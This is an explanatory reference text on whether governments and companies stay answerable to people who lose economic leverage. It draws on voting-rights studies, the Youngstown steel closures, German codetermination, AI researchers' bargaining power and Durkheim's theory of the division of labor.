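The US territory of Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and 29 of the 48 states had given women at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment did so nationally in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) examines what changed in each state when women could vote. Legislators began voting differently almost at once, and local spending on public health rose by about 35 percent. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

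The money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene, and deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent. A general rise in living standards would probably have reduced deaths from other causes too. Women's organizations were also growing in these years and might have won some of this spending without the vote. But 19 states gave women the vote only when the Nineteenth Amendment forced them to, which makes it easier to separate the effect of voting from the effect of changing local attitudes.

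These women ran households and raised the next generation of workers, and some earned wages. The economy needed this work just as much in the year before they could vote.

Politicians also had to believe that women might use their votes. In 1921 Congress funded a national program for the health of mothers and infants, largely because its members feared that women would punish them at the polls. By 1929 it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the funding lapse that year.

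The Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave many Black Southerners a vote that state officials had denied them for decades. Seven of the eleven Southern states had required voters to pass a literacy test, which officials used to reject Black applicants even if they could read. Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations before and after the act. They did this both in states that had used the test and in Southern states that had not. In the literacy-test states, Black registration rose from about 34 to 57 percent between 1964 and 1968. Over the next decade and a half, counties there received about 5 percent more state money per person for each additional 10 percentage points of Black residents.

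This came to 12.4 percent for the average county in those states. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives a figure of 16.4 percent, apparently from the later published version. Most state aid went to schools, and more Black teenagers enrolled in places that received more aid.

The South had no Black governors in this period and few Black legislators, so white politicians made most of these decisions. George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, promised "segregation forever" at his inauguration in 1963. In the 1970s he crowned a Black homecoming queen at the state university and told a conference of mayors that all God's children were equal.

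Farms needed Black workers less and less during these years, as machines went from picking about half of America's cotton in 1960 to nearly all of it by 1970. Yet Black communities in cotton counties gained state money, when they should have lost it if governments mainly served people whose work they needed. However, many Black Southerners moved into other jobs, so the economy as a whole still needed them. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that planters had opposed federal welfare programs partly to keep a cheap and loyal workforce, and had less reason to oppose them once they had machines. A falling need for labor may therefore have weakened the opposition to Black people's rights.

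The clearest case is Brazil, where new voting machines effectively gave people the vote, though nobody had set out to do so. Until 1994, Brazilians voted for legislators by writing a name or a five-digit number on a paper ballot. Nearly a quarter of adults could not read or write a simple note, and many ballots were blank or invalid. The government then introduced machines that had a keypad like a telephone's, showed the candidate's photograph, and warned people who typed a wrong number. It mainly wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply, but the number of wasted votes also fell, which the machine's chief designer called a surprise.

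In 1998, Brazil had only enough electronic voting machines for municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares municipalities just above and below this cutoff. The machines prevented the loss of votes equal to more than 10 percent of turnout, with a larger effect where more people were illiterate. Every municipality had the machines by 2002, so states with many large towns saw most of the effect early and other states saw it later, and health spending changed on the same schedule.

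Fujiwara estimates that counting the votes of roughly a tenth of the electorate raised state health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. Neither measure changed for better-educated mothers, whose families relied less on public clinics.

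The voters in Brazil had the same jobs before and after the voting machines arrived, and they had not gone on strike or threatened to revolt. This is strong evidence that votes can change what a government does even if nothing else about the voters changes.

### Losing the vote while still needed

Black Southerners had first won the vote after the Civil War, but between 1870 and 1910 Southern states introduced poll taxes and literacy tests to stop them from voting. Cotton landowners still depended heavily on Black workers. If being needed were enough to protect people, losing the vote should have done these workers little harm.

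*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar farms and racial attitudes but different voting laws. Each new voting restriction reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent. The number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10 to 23 percent, with no significant change in white schools. Farmland gained 3.5 percent in value, even though some Black workers left. Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 percent.

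Black families' work still gave them some protection. The economist Robert Margo found that local governments kept providing some schooling because these families would otherwise move to places with better schools. In 1910 the head of North Carolina's schools warned that cutting this schooling further would drive workers away and cause "a complication of the labor problem". Being needed apparently secured a minimum of schooling, though less than the vote had secured.

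The Fifteenth Amendment, which banned racial discrimination in voting, remained in the Constitution. But the federal government became less willing to enforce it, and in 1894 Congress repealed the laws that allowed federal agents to police elections. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) finds that Black people made greater economic and social progress after the Civil War in places with more federal troops and more offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that helped former slaves. These gains were smaller in cotton-plantation areas, where landowners had the most use for Black labor.

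People can also keep the vote but lose much of its value. If a whole city elects every member of its council, a white majority that votes together can win every seat. Good Authority's *The hidden effects of the Voting Rights Act* (2026) describes a study by Ferran Elias and Andreas Kyriacou of 130 cities between 1970 and 1990. Many of these cities switched to electing council members by district, often because of lawsuits. The switch raised the Black share of council seats by 20 percentage points. Cities that switched spent more on water and fire protection, though not on police, roads or parks, and more Black homes gained complete plumbing. In 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*, and some opponents of the ruling fear that cities will return to citywide elections.

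### Retired voters

Retired people cannot strike, and their spending depends largely on pensions that governments could cut. Yet they have a great deal of political influence in most rich democracies. They vote at higher rates than younger people, and their numbers are growing.

Vlandas and Abel Bojar found that pensioners punished governments for inflation but not for unemployment across 65 elections in more than 25 countries (Vlandas 2023, *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*). This makes sense for people who live on fixed incomes and have no job to lose. Vlandas argues that governments respond by protecting pensions and keeping inflation low, while neglecting education, childcare and economic growth.

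Countries with older populations spend more on pensions, partly because they have more pensioners to pay, whether or not those pensioners have any influence. Vlandas notes that each pensioner does not necessarily receive more. The claim that older voters hold back growth is also hard to establish, since an aging population slows growth in other ways.

British politics provides more direct evidence. Under the "triple lock", the state pension normally rises each year by the highest of inflation, average wage growth or 2.5 percent. In 2024 a new Labour government took winter heating payments away from about 10 million pensioners. After Labour did badly in local elections in May 2025, the government restored the payments to most of them.

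### Elections and famine

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. In his account, people often starve because they cannot afford food, even when there is enough nearby. A typical victim is a farm laborer who loses work in a drought and has nothing left to bargain with. Famines seldom affect more than 5 or 10 percent of a population, so a government can usually prevent one at modest cost, for example by paying people to build roads. Elections and a free press give it a strong reason to do so.

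Up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when India was under British rule. The authorities and large employers supplied cheap food to workers in Calcutta, whose industries mattered to the war, while landless laborers in the countryside starved. The thesis that institutions answer to people whose work they need would predict this, but few of the victims could vote either. When drought hit the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, India's elected governments fed laborers while farms had no work for them, through public works that employed about five million people at their peak.

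Critics of Amartya Sen's claim that famines don't occur in functioning democracies, such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin, point to famines under elected governments, including those in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that these countries were not functioning democracies, or that too few people died to call the events famines, but this could easily make Sen's claim true by definition. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, has emphasized that India's British rulers adopted rules for famine relief in the 1880s. These rules prevented some famines long before most Indians could vote, although they failed badly in 1943.

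Sen also acknowledged that democracies are much worse at preventing ordinary hunger, which rarely makes the news. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years outnumbered those from China's famine of 1958–61. China had achieved its lower death rate without competitive elections. Elections seem to help people with no economic leverage most when their suffering is sudden, visible and cheap to prevent. Famine victims are rarely numerous enough to decide an election, so they also need other voters to care about them.

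### Whether these groups borrow leverage from workers

A defender of the dependence thesis can argue that women, drought victims and pensioners all had working relatives to protect them. All three groups also lived under institutions that dependence on people's work may have helped to create and might still sustain. On this view, votes look effective only because the voters belong to a society that needs most of its members' work.

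Having relatives who work cannot explain the strongest results. American mothers had working husbands both before and after they could vote, and Brazil's voting machines did not change anyone's family, but policy in both countries changed when the votes did.

Children cannot vote, but they have working relatives and will become workers themselves, whereas retired people can vote but mostly will never work again. If governments mainly looked after people they expected to need, children should do better than retired people. In the United States, the official poverty rate for people aged 65 and over fell from 28.5 percent in 1966 to 9.9 percent in 2024, while the rate for children fell from 17.6 percent to 14.3 percent. However, workers pay into the American pension system throughout their careers, so many people think of pensions as earned. The official poverty figures also exclude governments'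 heavy spending on schools.

Workers expect to grow old, which probably helps pensioners by giving workers a selfish reason to support pensions. A 1996 American law comes closer to testing what happens without such an expectation. Congress made most noncitizen legal immigrants ineligible for a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, but let citizens keep it. Both groups included many people whom no employer needed, but only the citizens could vote, and few citizens could expect to become immigrants. The next year, Congress restored the benefit to immigrants who had already been receiving it. The vote seems to have mattered, but other people's sympathy and lobbying evidently did too. Voters in towns that have lost their industry are another hard case, because workers elsewhere may not expect the same thing to happen to them.

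The hardest objection to answer is that elections themselves would not survive if governments stopped needing people's work. Needing people's labor does not reliably protect their vote, since landowners in the American South who relied on Black workers helped take the vote away from them. But showing that elections can survive without this need would require finding a democracy that could do without most of its citizens' work.

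The Pacific island of Nauru came fairly close to not needing its citizens' work. After independence in 1968, phosphate mining made it extremely rich for its size. Foreign workers did much of the mining, and citizens paid no income tax. Nauru kept holding contested elections, and parliament often removed governments, but those governments still wasted most of the country's wealth. Nauru is a weak test because it had fewer than 10,000 citizens, who also staffed its government, and its rulers had no large army. Rulers with a powerful security force might find it easier to abandon elections.

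### How much more the rich get

The right to vote does not seem to give rich and poor people equal influence over government. In a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed changes to American policy, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the government adopted about 18 percent of changes when a fifth of affluent people supported them, and about 45 percent when four fifths did. Once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect.

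This result is less secure than its fame suggests. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of the United States and other democracies. Where a study compared rich and poor people, it could find the following:

| Whose preferences policy followed more closely | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rich people's | about 65% |
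| Poor people's | 12% |
| Both about equally | 5% |
| Unclear | 18% |

The measured gap in political influence between rich and poor people depends heavily on the method. The two groups often want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose wishes a government follows. Researchers had about an 8 percent chance of finding that policy followed the rich and went against the poor when they analyzed each income group separately, and a 59 percent chance when they analyzed several groups together. Richer people also tend to know more about politics, so surveys may measure their views more accurately, which can make them look more influential than they are.

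Another approach is to look only at cases where groups disagree. Elkjær and Klitgaard cite a study by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, which used Gilens's data and found that rich and middle-income Americans took opposite sides on only about one proposal in ten. On those proposals, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Poor people fare worse in most of this research, and only about a third of the estimates show policy clearly moving in the direction they want.

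The gap is at least as large in European democracies, where campaign donations matter less. It is also no larger on economic issues than on other issues, though rich people have the most to gain from influence there. Both findings are evidence against money in politics as the explanation. Lower turnout among poor people may explain part of the gap.

These studies do not directly test the dependence thesis, because having a low income is different from being unnecessary. A cleaner may be poor but badly needed, and an heir may be rich without working. But governments depend on rich people for investment, and politicians often depend on them for donations. If automation eliminated wages and left most income with the owners of machines, many middle-class people would join the income group that now has the least influence. That group would then be a majority, and many of its members would be used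 to voting and following politics.

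## What makes companies answer to workers, customers and towns

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and everyone else has to influence the company in some other way. The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice.

At a bus company, passengers can switch to cars, drivers can quit or work slowly, lenders can refuse to finance new buses, and the city can withdraw the operating license. Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint when the people making it might take one of these steps.

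But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though their customers could send goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service left first, so the railways lost their most forceful critics, and public money covered the lost revenue. Exit puts pressure on a company only if losing those people hurts it. Companies can also leave, which may hurt a town badly.

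### The Youngstown steel mills

In September 1977, Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced that it would close most of its largest mill near Youngstown, Ohio, eliminating about 5,000 jobs. U.S. Steel owned two other aging mills in the area, and their workers feared that they would be next. According to the federal appeals court ruling *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* (Sixth Circuit, 1980), managers recorded telephone messages telling workers that there were no immediate plans to close the mills, but that the mills had to make a profit to survive. U.S. Steel had already prepared letters announcing both closures, dated August 25, 1977, but never mailed them.

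The workers agreed when managers asked to combine jobs and move people to afternoon shifts to save energy, although their unions could have objected. In September 1979, managers took some of the workers to dinner and told them their jobs had been saved. That November, U.S. Steel announced that it would close both mills, which employed 3,500 people. One worker, Frank Georges, had just bought a house and heard the news on his car radio while driving home from the bank.

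The workers' local unions, including Local 1330, asked the courts to make U.S. Steel keep the mills open or sell them to a community corporation. They argued first that the company had promised to keep the mills open if they became profitable. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise without a formal contract if people reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. The outcome depended largely on the meaning of "profitable". U.S. Steel's projections for 1980 showed the mills earning $32.4 million more than their direct costs, but losing $9.4 million after depreciation, selling expenses and other overheads. The courts accepted the company's definition, which included those overheads, so the mills had never met the condition.

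The second argument came from the trial judge, Thomas Lambros. At a hearing in February 1980, he pointed out that people in the valley had built schools and roads, and planned their lives, around steel. He said, "It seems to me that a property right has arisen" from this long relationship. He doubted that such a right could force U.S. Steel to stay, but thought it might prevent the company from leaving the area in ruins. The unions added the idea to their case and asked that the company pay to rehabilitate the community as part of the cost of closing.

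Lambros then ruled against them because he could find no such right in American law. The appeals court agreed, though it expressed great sympathy. It knew of no constitutional provision, statute or earlier case that would let it order a company to keep running mills the company considered unprofitable, and it thought legislatures should make policy on plant closings. The court revived only a claim that U.S. Steel had broken antitrust law by refusing to sell to a government-subsidized competitor. The workers never got to buy the mills.

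By 1979 the workers needed U.S. Steel far more than it needed them. A strike would have withheld work that the company no longer wanted. The law protected the company's ownership of the mills but not what the town had invested in them. So when the company stopped relying on the town, the decades they had relied on each other gave the town almost no protection.

The workers' lawyer, Lynd (2011), in *Remembering Local 1330*, thought they had lost partly because of the contract their union first negotiated with U.S. Steel in 1937. It left decisions about layoffs to management and banned strikes while it was in force. By 1977 the contract let the company close a plant in its "sole judgment" and entitled workers with ten or more years' service to eight weeks' severance pay. Unions might have used their greater leverage in better years to win stronger protection, although Lynd doubted that even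 radical tactics would normally have kept these mills open. He also blamed the national union for not supporting the case and the federal government for not providing money. Modernizing any of the closed mills would have cost at least $200 million, while the government had set aside $100 million in loan guarantees for all the country's steelmakers.

Congress could have given the workers' claim legal force. A 1979 bill would have required companies to give up to two years' notice of large closures, pay most displaced workers 85 percent of their wages for a year, and compensate local governments for lost taxes. The law Congress passed in 1988 required 60 days' notice.

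### Workers on company boards

German law gives workers a formal say in company decisions, a system called codetermination. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses executives and helps decide on large investments. In bigger companies they elect half, but shareholders have the deciding vote.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, tested whether these seats give workers more bargaining power. In 1994, Germany abolished the one-third rule for stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees founded on or after August 10, but kept it for those founded earlier. The researchers compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. They used another type of company, whose rules had not changed, to account for the difference in age.

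Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or on labor's share of revenue. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that the data rule out a wage increase of more than about 4 percent, whereas American union members typically earn 10 to 20 percent more than similar workers. Owners also did not invest less, as they might have if they had expected workers to claim the returns. In an earlier version of the study, Jäger and colleagues (2019) estimated that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital, but the 2026 review describes their capital intensity as at most slightly higher.

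A Finnish reform in 1991 brought small wage gains and larger gains in productivity. The survey *What Does Codetermination Do?* finds no effect of such reforms on national economies, though estimates for whole countries are imprecise. One likely reason is that shareholders can almost always outvote the workers. Another is that many European companies already consult their workers informally, and unions and labor laws protect them in other ways. The evidence therefore shows that a minority of seats adds little where workers are already fairly well protected, but not what a majority would achieve.

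Codetermination would also offer little protection against automation, because workers who lose their jobs lose the right to elect directors, though they can still vote in national elections. A German company founded today that automated enough jobs to fall below 500 employees would no longer have to give workers any board seats.

### AI researchers who are hard to replace

In November 2023, the staff of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, helped reverse the firing of their chief executive, Sam Altman, with a credible threat to leave. The board had fired him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

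Workers with leverage can make a company answer to them without making it answer to anyone else. When OpenAI's staff defeated its directors, they had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had a legal duty to put the company's public mission ahead of its investors.

Top AI researchers became even more valuable in 2025, when some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how they used their bargaining power. Staff at OpenAI say they helped persuade the company to stop resisting regulation. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political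 group that some researchers had criticized. At OpenAI's rival Anthropic, researchers complicated negotiations with the Pentagon.

It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI attributes its positions to its models' growing capabilities, and Curi notes that executives were also adapting to a public backlash and expected some regulation anyway.

Staff have also bypassed their employers and appealed to government. In July 2026, about a thousand people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies petitioned the US government, according to *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026). They wanted it to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026).

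But rare skills did not protect everyone. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintained that they had followed the company's norms and wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed that petition. Signing a petition is much easier than resigning together, and OpenAI may have thought it could manage without three people more easily than without 700.

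Staff victories can also be temporary. After thousands of Google employees protested a military contract in 2018, the company let it lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025.

AI models now write most of the code at the leading companies, but the top researchers have not yet lost their leverage. As long as someone still has to choose the experiments and judge the results, a company may lose more than it used to when a good researcher leaves, because that person now directs far more work. This would change if models could make those decisions too. Programmers whose main skill is writing code are probably losing leverage already.

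### Whether companies would still need customers

Companies that no longer needed workers might still need customers. Customers can punish a company by shopping elsewhere, but only if they have money and another seller to choose. Most people's money comes from wages, so widespread automation could reduce customers' power over companies as well as workers'.

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models whether business owners would try to prevent this. In the model, people buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner who can mass-produce it cheaply, but doing so requires a team of skilled staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good. AI replaces the skilled staff, which lowers costs but also eliminates skilled wages, leaving everyone with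 what they can earn from unskilled work.

Suppose unskilled work pays 100, each good sells for 10, and mass production with AI costs 4 per unit. People can afford the first ten goods, and each sale earns the owner 6. Now suppose the government taxes profits at 50 percent and shares the money equally as a basic income. The extra spending creates profits on more goods, which the government also taxes, until each person receives about 43:

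| | No tax | 50 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's income | 100 | 143 |
| Goods each person can afford | 10 | 14 |
| Profit per customer on the 5th good | 6 | 3 |
| Profit per customer on the 14th good | 0 | 3 |
| All owners' profit per customer | 60 | 43 |

The owner of the fifth good sells to everyone anyway, so the tax only costs them money, but the owner of the fourteenth good has no customers without the tax. If that second owner controlled policy, people would get a basic income just large enough to buy the good. If the government could not collect enough tax to pay for this, the owner might prefer to restrict AI and keep people in skilled jobs.

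If owners instead compete to pay politicians for the policy they want, Saint-Paul finds that the policy with the largest total profit is adopted. In the example, the tax reduces total profit from 60 to 43, so the makers of necessities can outbid the makers of luxuries and there is no basic income. Lobbyists would block AI only if they expected high taxes to come with it.

In the model, owners have all the political power, so it cannot show what voters would do. Everyone also keeps earning money from unskilled work. If those wages disappeared too, even the makers of necessities would lose their customers unless the government supported people. Owners as a group could not profit by paying for that support themselves. If they gave people 100 to spend on their goods, they would get the 100 back but lose whatever the goods cost to make. They could instead use the same machines to produce things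 for one another or for the government, so companies would still need buyers, but not necessarily their current customers.

### Governments' need for investment

Governments rely on companies to invest because voters blame the government when jobs disappear. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that this gives business a privileged position. A government can forbid a company to pollute a river, but it usually cannot order one to build a factory, so it has to offer inducements. Officials will think about what investors want even if no one lobbies them.

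The essay *Politics is no Match for Business* applies this idea to the car company Tesla and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where it built a factory. In 2024, more than 60 percent of voters in a local poll opposed Tesla's plan to expand. The poll was not binding, and the local council approved a smaller expansion three months later.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to ask how far dependence on capital limits governments. They concluded that almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment, once the right taxes and transfers are in place. Investment is at risk earlier, when investors expect such a policy but it has not yet taken effect.

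Suppose a government puts a 50 percent tax on profits that owners spend on themselves, but none on profits they reinvest. An owner with 100 in profit can spend 50 now, or invest the 100, have 110 next year and spend 55 then. Waiting brings a 10 percent gain, as it would without a tax. But if the tax doesn't start until next year, the owner can spend the full 100 now or only 55 by waiting, and so has a reason not to invest. An owner who can move money abroad has another way to avoid the tax.

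If this is right, a government could support people who had lost their wages without driving investment away, but it would have to get through the transition. That might be harder if labor's share of income were smaller. In a textbook model where each input earns what it adds to output, losing 1 percent of capital would reduce American business output by about 0.5 percent today, and by 0.9 percent if labor's share fell to a tenth. Investors could then do more damage by leaving, and workers would have less to threaten in return.

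Companies would still need land, electricity and permits, so towns would have some leverage that does not depend on anyone's work. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data center after residents objected to how much water and power it would use. The developer switched to a cooling system that needed much less water and pursued the project outside the city limits.

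## Durkheim's theory that the division of labor binds people together

Tucson's council could turn a data center away because the developer wanted something from the city. Émile Durkheim argued in *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893) that people who need each other's work also develop obligations to each other, which they often honor even when nobody can force them to. If he was right, institutions may treat people decently partly because of moral ties, which could outlast those people's power to strike. But the ties come from having a role in a common effort, so they might weaken if most people lost that role.

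### Likeness, difference and two kinds of law

Durkheim wanted to explain how people could become more independent while relying more on society. He argued that two kinds of bond hold societies together. Mechanical solidarity joins people who are alike. They share beliefs, customs and often the same kind of work, and they treat an offense against those beliefs as an attack on everyone. Organic solidarity joins people who do different jobs and rely on one another, like the organs of a body. Durkheim thought organic solidarity gradually replaced mechanical solidarity as societies divided labor further.

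Nobody can observe solidarity directly, so Durkheim used law as its visible sign. Penal law punishes people for acts that shock nearly everyone, and he linked it to mechanical solidarity. Civil, commercial and administrative law mostly aim to put things right, for example by making a tenant pay overdue rent, and few people feel outraged when someone breaks a lease. He called this restitutive law and linked it to organic solidarity. He could then compare the strength of the two bonds by counting how many rules of each kind a society had. He argued that the first five books of the Bible contain little except penal rules, while modern legal codes consist mostly of restitutive ones.

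Marriage was one of Durkheim's examples of a bond based on difference. He thought that husband and wife complete each other, so each keeps a mental image of the other that lasts much longer than any exchange of services. As evidence that the sexes had grown more different, he cited measurements of men's and women's skulls, research that scientists have long since discredited. The example still makes his meaning clear. When one partner cooks and the other earns, each would lose more than a service if the other left.

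### The rules behind a contract

Durkheim was arguing partly against the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought private contracts could hold an industrial society together with very little help from the state. Durkheim replied that nothing is less constant than self-interest: "Today, it unites me to you; tomorrow, it will make me your enemy."

He also pointed out that contracts work only because of rules that the parties never negotiated. Suppose a contract for a house gives only the price and the date. French law in Durkheim's time still required the seller to repay the price if the house turned out to belong to someone else and the buyer had not known of the risk. It also let a judge give the buyer more time to pay, and it added to every contract whatever fairness and custom normally required in such a deal. People make too many agreements to work all this out each time, so they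 rely on rules that sum up the experience of many earlier buyers and sellers.

In Durkheim's account, such rules grow out of the division of labor itself. People in different jobs deal with one another repeatedly, and their ways of doing so become habits and then duties. Some of these duties become law, while others remain professional customs that no court enforces.

Durkheim knew that being needed also gives people bargaining power. He noted that employers in large-scale industry depend more on their workers, who can stop production by acting together. But he thought cooperation would be very fragile if people kept their agreements only through fear or force.

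If the bus company from the start of this reference gives its drivers enough rest because they have leverage, a ban on strikes should make it less generous. The ban should make little difference if managers feel they owe the drivers rest for their work. Driverless buses would remove the drivers' leverage at once. The managers' sense of obligation might last longer, at least toward people they had worked with, but it is hard to see how they would come to feel it toward people they had never employed.

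### Three ways the bond can fail

Industrial conflict was common in Durkheim's France, so he had to explain why dividing labor so often failed to bring people together. Book 3 of *The Division of Labor in Society* describes three abnormal forms of the division of labor, and each has different implications for a society in which most people lose their roles.

In the anomic form, people depend on one another but have no settled rules for their dealings. One of Durkheim's examples was the 70 percent rise in business failures in France between 1845 and 1869. He thought that markets had grown so large that producers could no longer see how much their customers wanted. In factories, machines had changed the relations between workers and employers faster than new rules could develop. This meaning of anomie is narrower than the one he developed in *Suicide* (1897), where he applied it to people's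 desires and expectations.

Durkheim also thought that repetitive work degraded people only if they could not see what it was for. Some reformers wanted to remedy this by giving workers a general education. He approved of workers taking an interest in art and literature, but doubted that this would help someone whose employer treated them as a machine all day, and thought it might even make the job harder to bear.

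Automation could easily cause a period of anomie, because there is no custom for what the owners of machines owe people whose work they no longer need. Durkheim expected rules to develop wherever people stay in close contact for long enough, so workers and employers might eventually have settled their differences. But people with no role would have few regular dealings with the owners, so waiting might not help them.

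In the forced division of labor, rules exist but are unjust. They keep people in positions that do not suit their abilities, as a caste system does, or make them accept unfair terms. Durkheim thought inherited wealth had a similar effect. If one side can afford to wait and the other must take any price to eat, their agreement is not really free. He concluded that there "cannot be rich and poor at birth without there being unjust contracts."

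By this standard, if a few families had inherited the machines and the rest of the population needed an income from them, almost any agreement between the two groups would be unfair. A guaranteed income would help a good deal, because people could refuse bad terms, but it would not give them work that suited their abilities, which Durkheim also thought solidarity required.

Durkheim gave no name to the third form, in which people have specialized jobs but too little to do in them. He wrote that officials at the late Roman court had extremely specialized duties, yet the result was close to anarchy. He explained this with a comparison from Spencer. A person who stops breathing is in serious trouble within a minute or two, because every organ constantly needs oxygen. A frog can last much longer, since it needs less oxygen and takes some in through its skin. In the same way, people need one another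 constantly when they are busy but only now and then when they have little to do.

This form most closely resembles an economy that has automated most of its work but kept people on the payroll. Durkheim would expect the bond between people to weaken even if an employer gave everyone a title and a few token tasks. He wanted managers to cut useless tasks and give each worker enough to do, but that is possible only if there is enough useful work. If he was right, shortening everyone's hours to share the remaining work should also weaken the bond. French workers now work about half as many hours a year as they did in the 1870s, but they do not seem to depend on one another any less. How busy people are may therefore matter less than he thought, as long as others still rely on what they do.

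All three forms assume that people have some function, so none of them covers people who lose their role altogether. The best protection for these people in Durkheim's work is the belief in the dignity of every individual, which doesn't depend on having a job. He thought this was the one shared belief that grew stronger as others faded. In 1893 he doubted that it could hold a society together, because it attaches people to individuals and not to society. He relied on it far more in 1898, when he defended the rights of Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer whom a French court had wrongly convicted of treason.

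Durkheim may have moved away from his earlier theory more generally. Hawkins (1979), in *Continuity and Change in Durkheim's Theory of Social Solidarity*, calls it controversial whether the theory remained crucial to Durkheim's later work. If Durkheim came to think that modern societies are held together mainly by shared ideals, mass unemployment would threaten solidarity less than the 1893 book implies.

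### How a government stays in touch with its people

Durkheim applied his ideas to government in lectures from the 1890s, published after his death as *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*. He described the state as a group of officials who think and decide on society's behalf. He considered a government more democratic if it communicated more closely with citizens and opened more of social life to deliberation, and gave less weight to how many people took part in governing. He thought officials needed to know what citizens thought and experienced, and citizens needed to understand what officials were doing.

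Durkheim wanted other groups to stand between individuals and the state. He thought the state was too remote from most people's lives to know them well, and that isolated individuals could not keep a powerful state in check. In the preface he added to *The Division of Labor* in 1902, he called a mass of unorganized individuals under an overgrown state "a veritable sociological monstrosity". He also did not want officials simply to follow public opinion, because he thought this would make government erratic.

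Durkheim thought that groups based on occupation could do this best, because work takes up so much of people's lives, while ties to a town or district were weakening. He proposed to replace the guilds, which France had abolished in 1791, with national bodies for each industry. Elected councils would run these bodies and set rules on pay, hours and duties. The bodies might also replace districts as the basis for elections to parliament. He suggested that they could take charge of property when its owner died, if societies one day abolished inheritance. The groups would protect people from the state, and the state would stop the groups from tyrannizing their members.

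In this scheme, people without an occupation would have no group to speak for them. Other kinds of groups might represent them. AARP, an American association for people over 50, has tens of millions of members, many of them retired, and lobbies Congress effectively. Durkheim wrote before most workers could expect a long retirement, so he had less reason to imagine political groups of retirees.

A bigger problem is that communication is only part of accountability. Communication may make a government explain itself, but it does not let people punish the government if the explanation is bad. A government could learn a great deal about its citizens through surveillance without answering them. An occupational group also protects people from the state only if it is independent. After destroying the free unions, Benito Mussolini's government in Italy set up corporations that brought employers and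 workers together by industry, but used them to extend its control.

### Evidence against the theory

In a 1934 review of the book, the American sociologist Robert Merton questioned Durkheim's link between types of law and types of solidarity. Field research had shown that societies with little specialization had civil law as well as penal law. For example, the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski had described how fishing villages in the Trobriand Islands, near New Guinea, traded fish for vegetables from inland villages. Each side had a strict duty to repay the other. This counts against Durkheim's history of law, but it supports his idea that people who exchange the products of different work come to feel obligations.

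The sociologists Richard Schwartz and James Miller tested the history more systematically in *Legal Evolution and Societal Complexity* (1964), comparing 51 societies to see which legal institutions appeared together. Societies usually had mediators before police, and police before specialist advocates to argue cases. Many societies with very little specialization had mediation and payment of damages, but police appeared only in those with a substantial division of labor. Durkheim's theory suggests the opposite order, with punishment first and restitution later.

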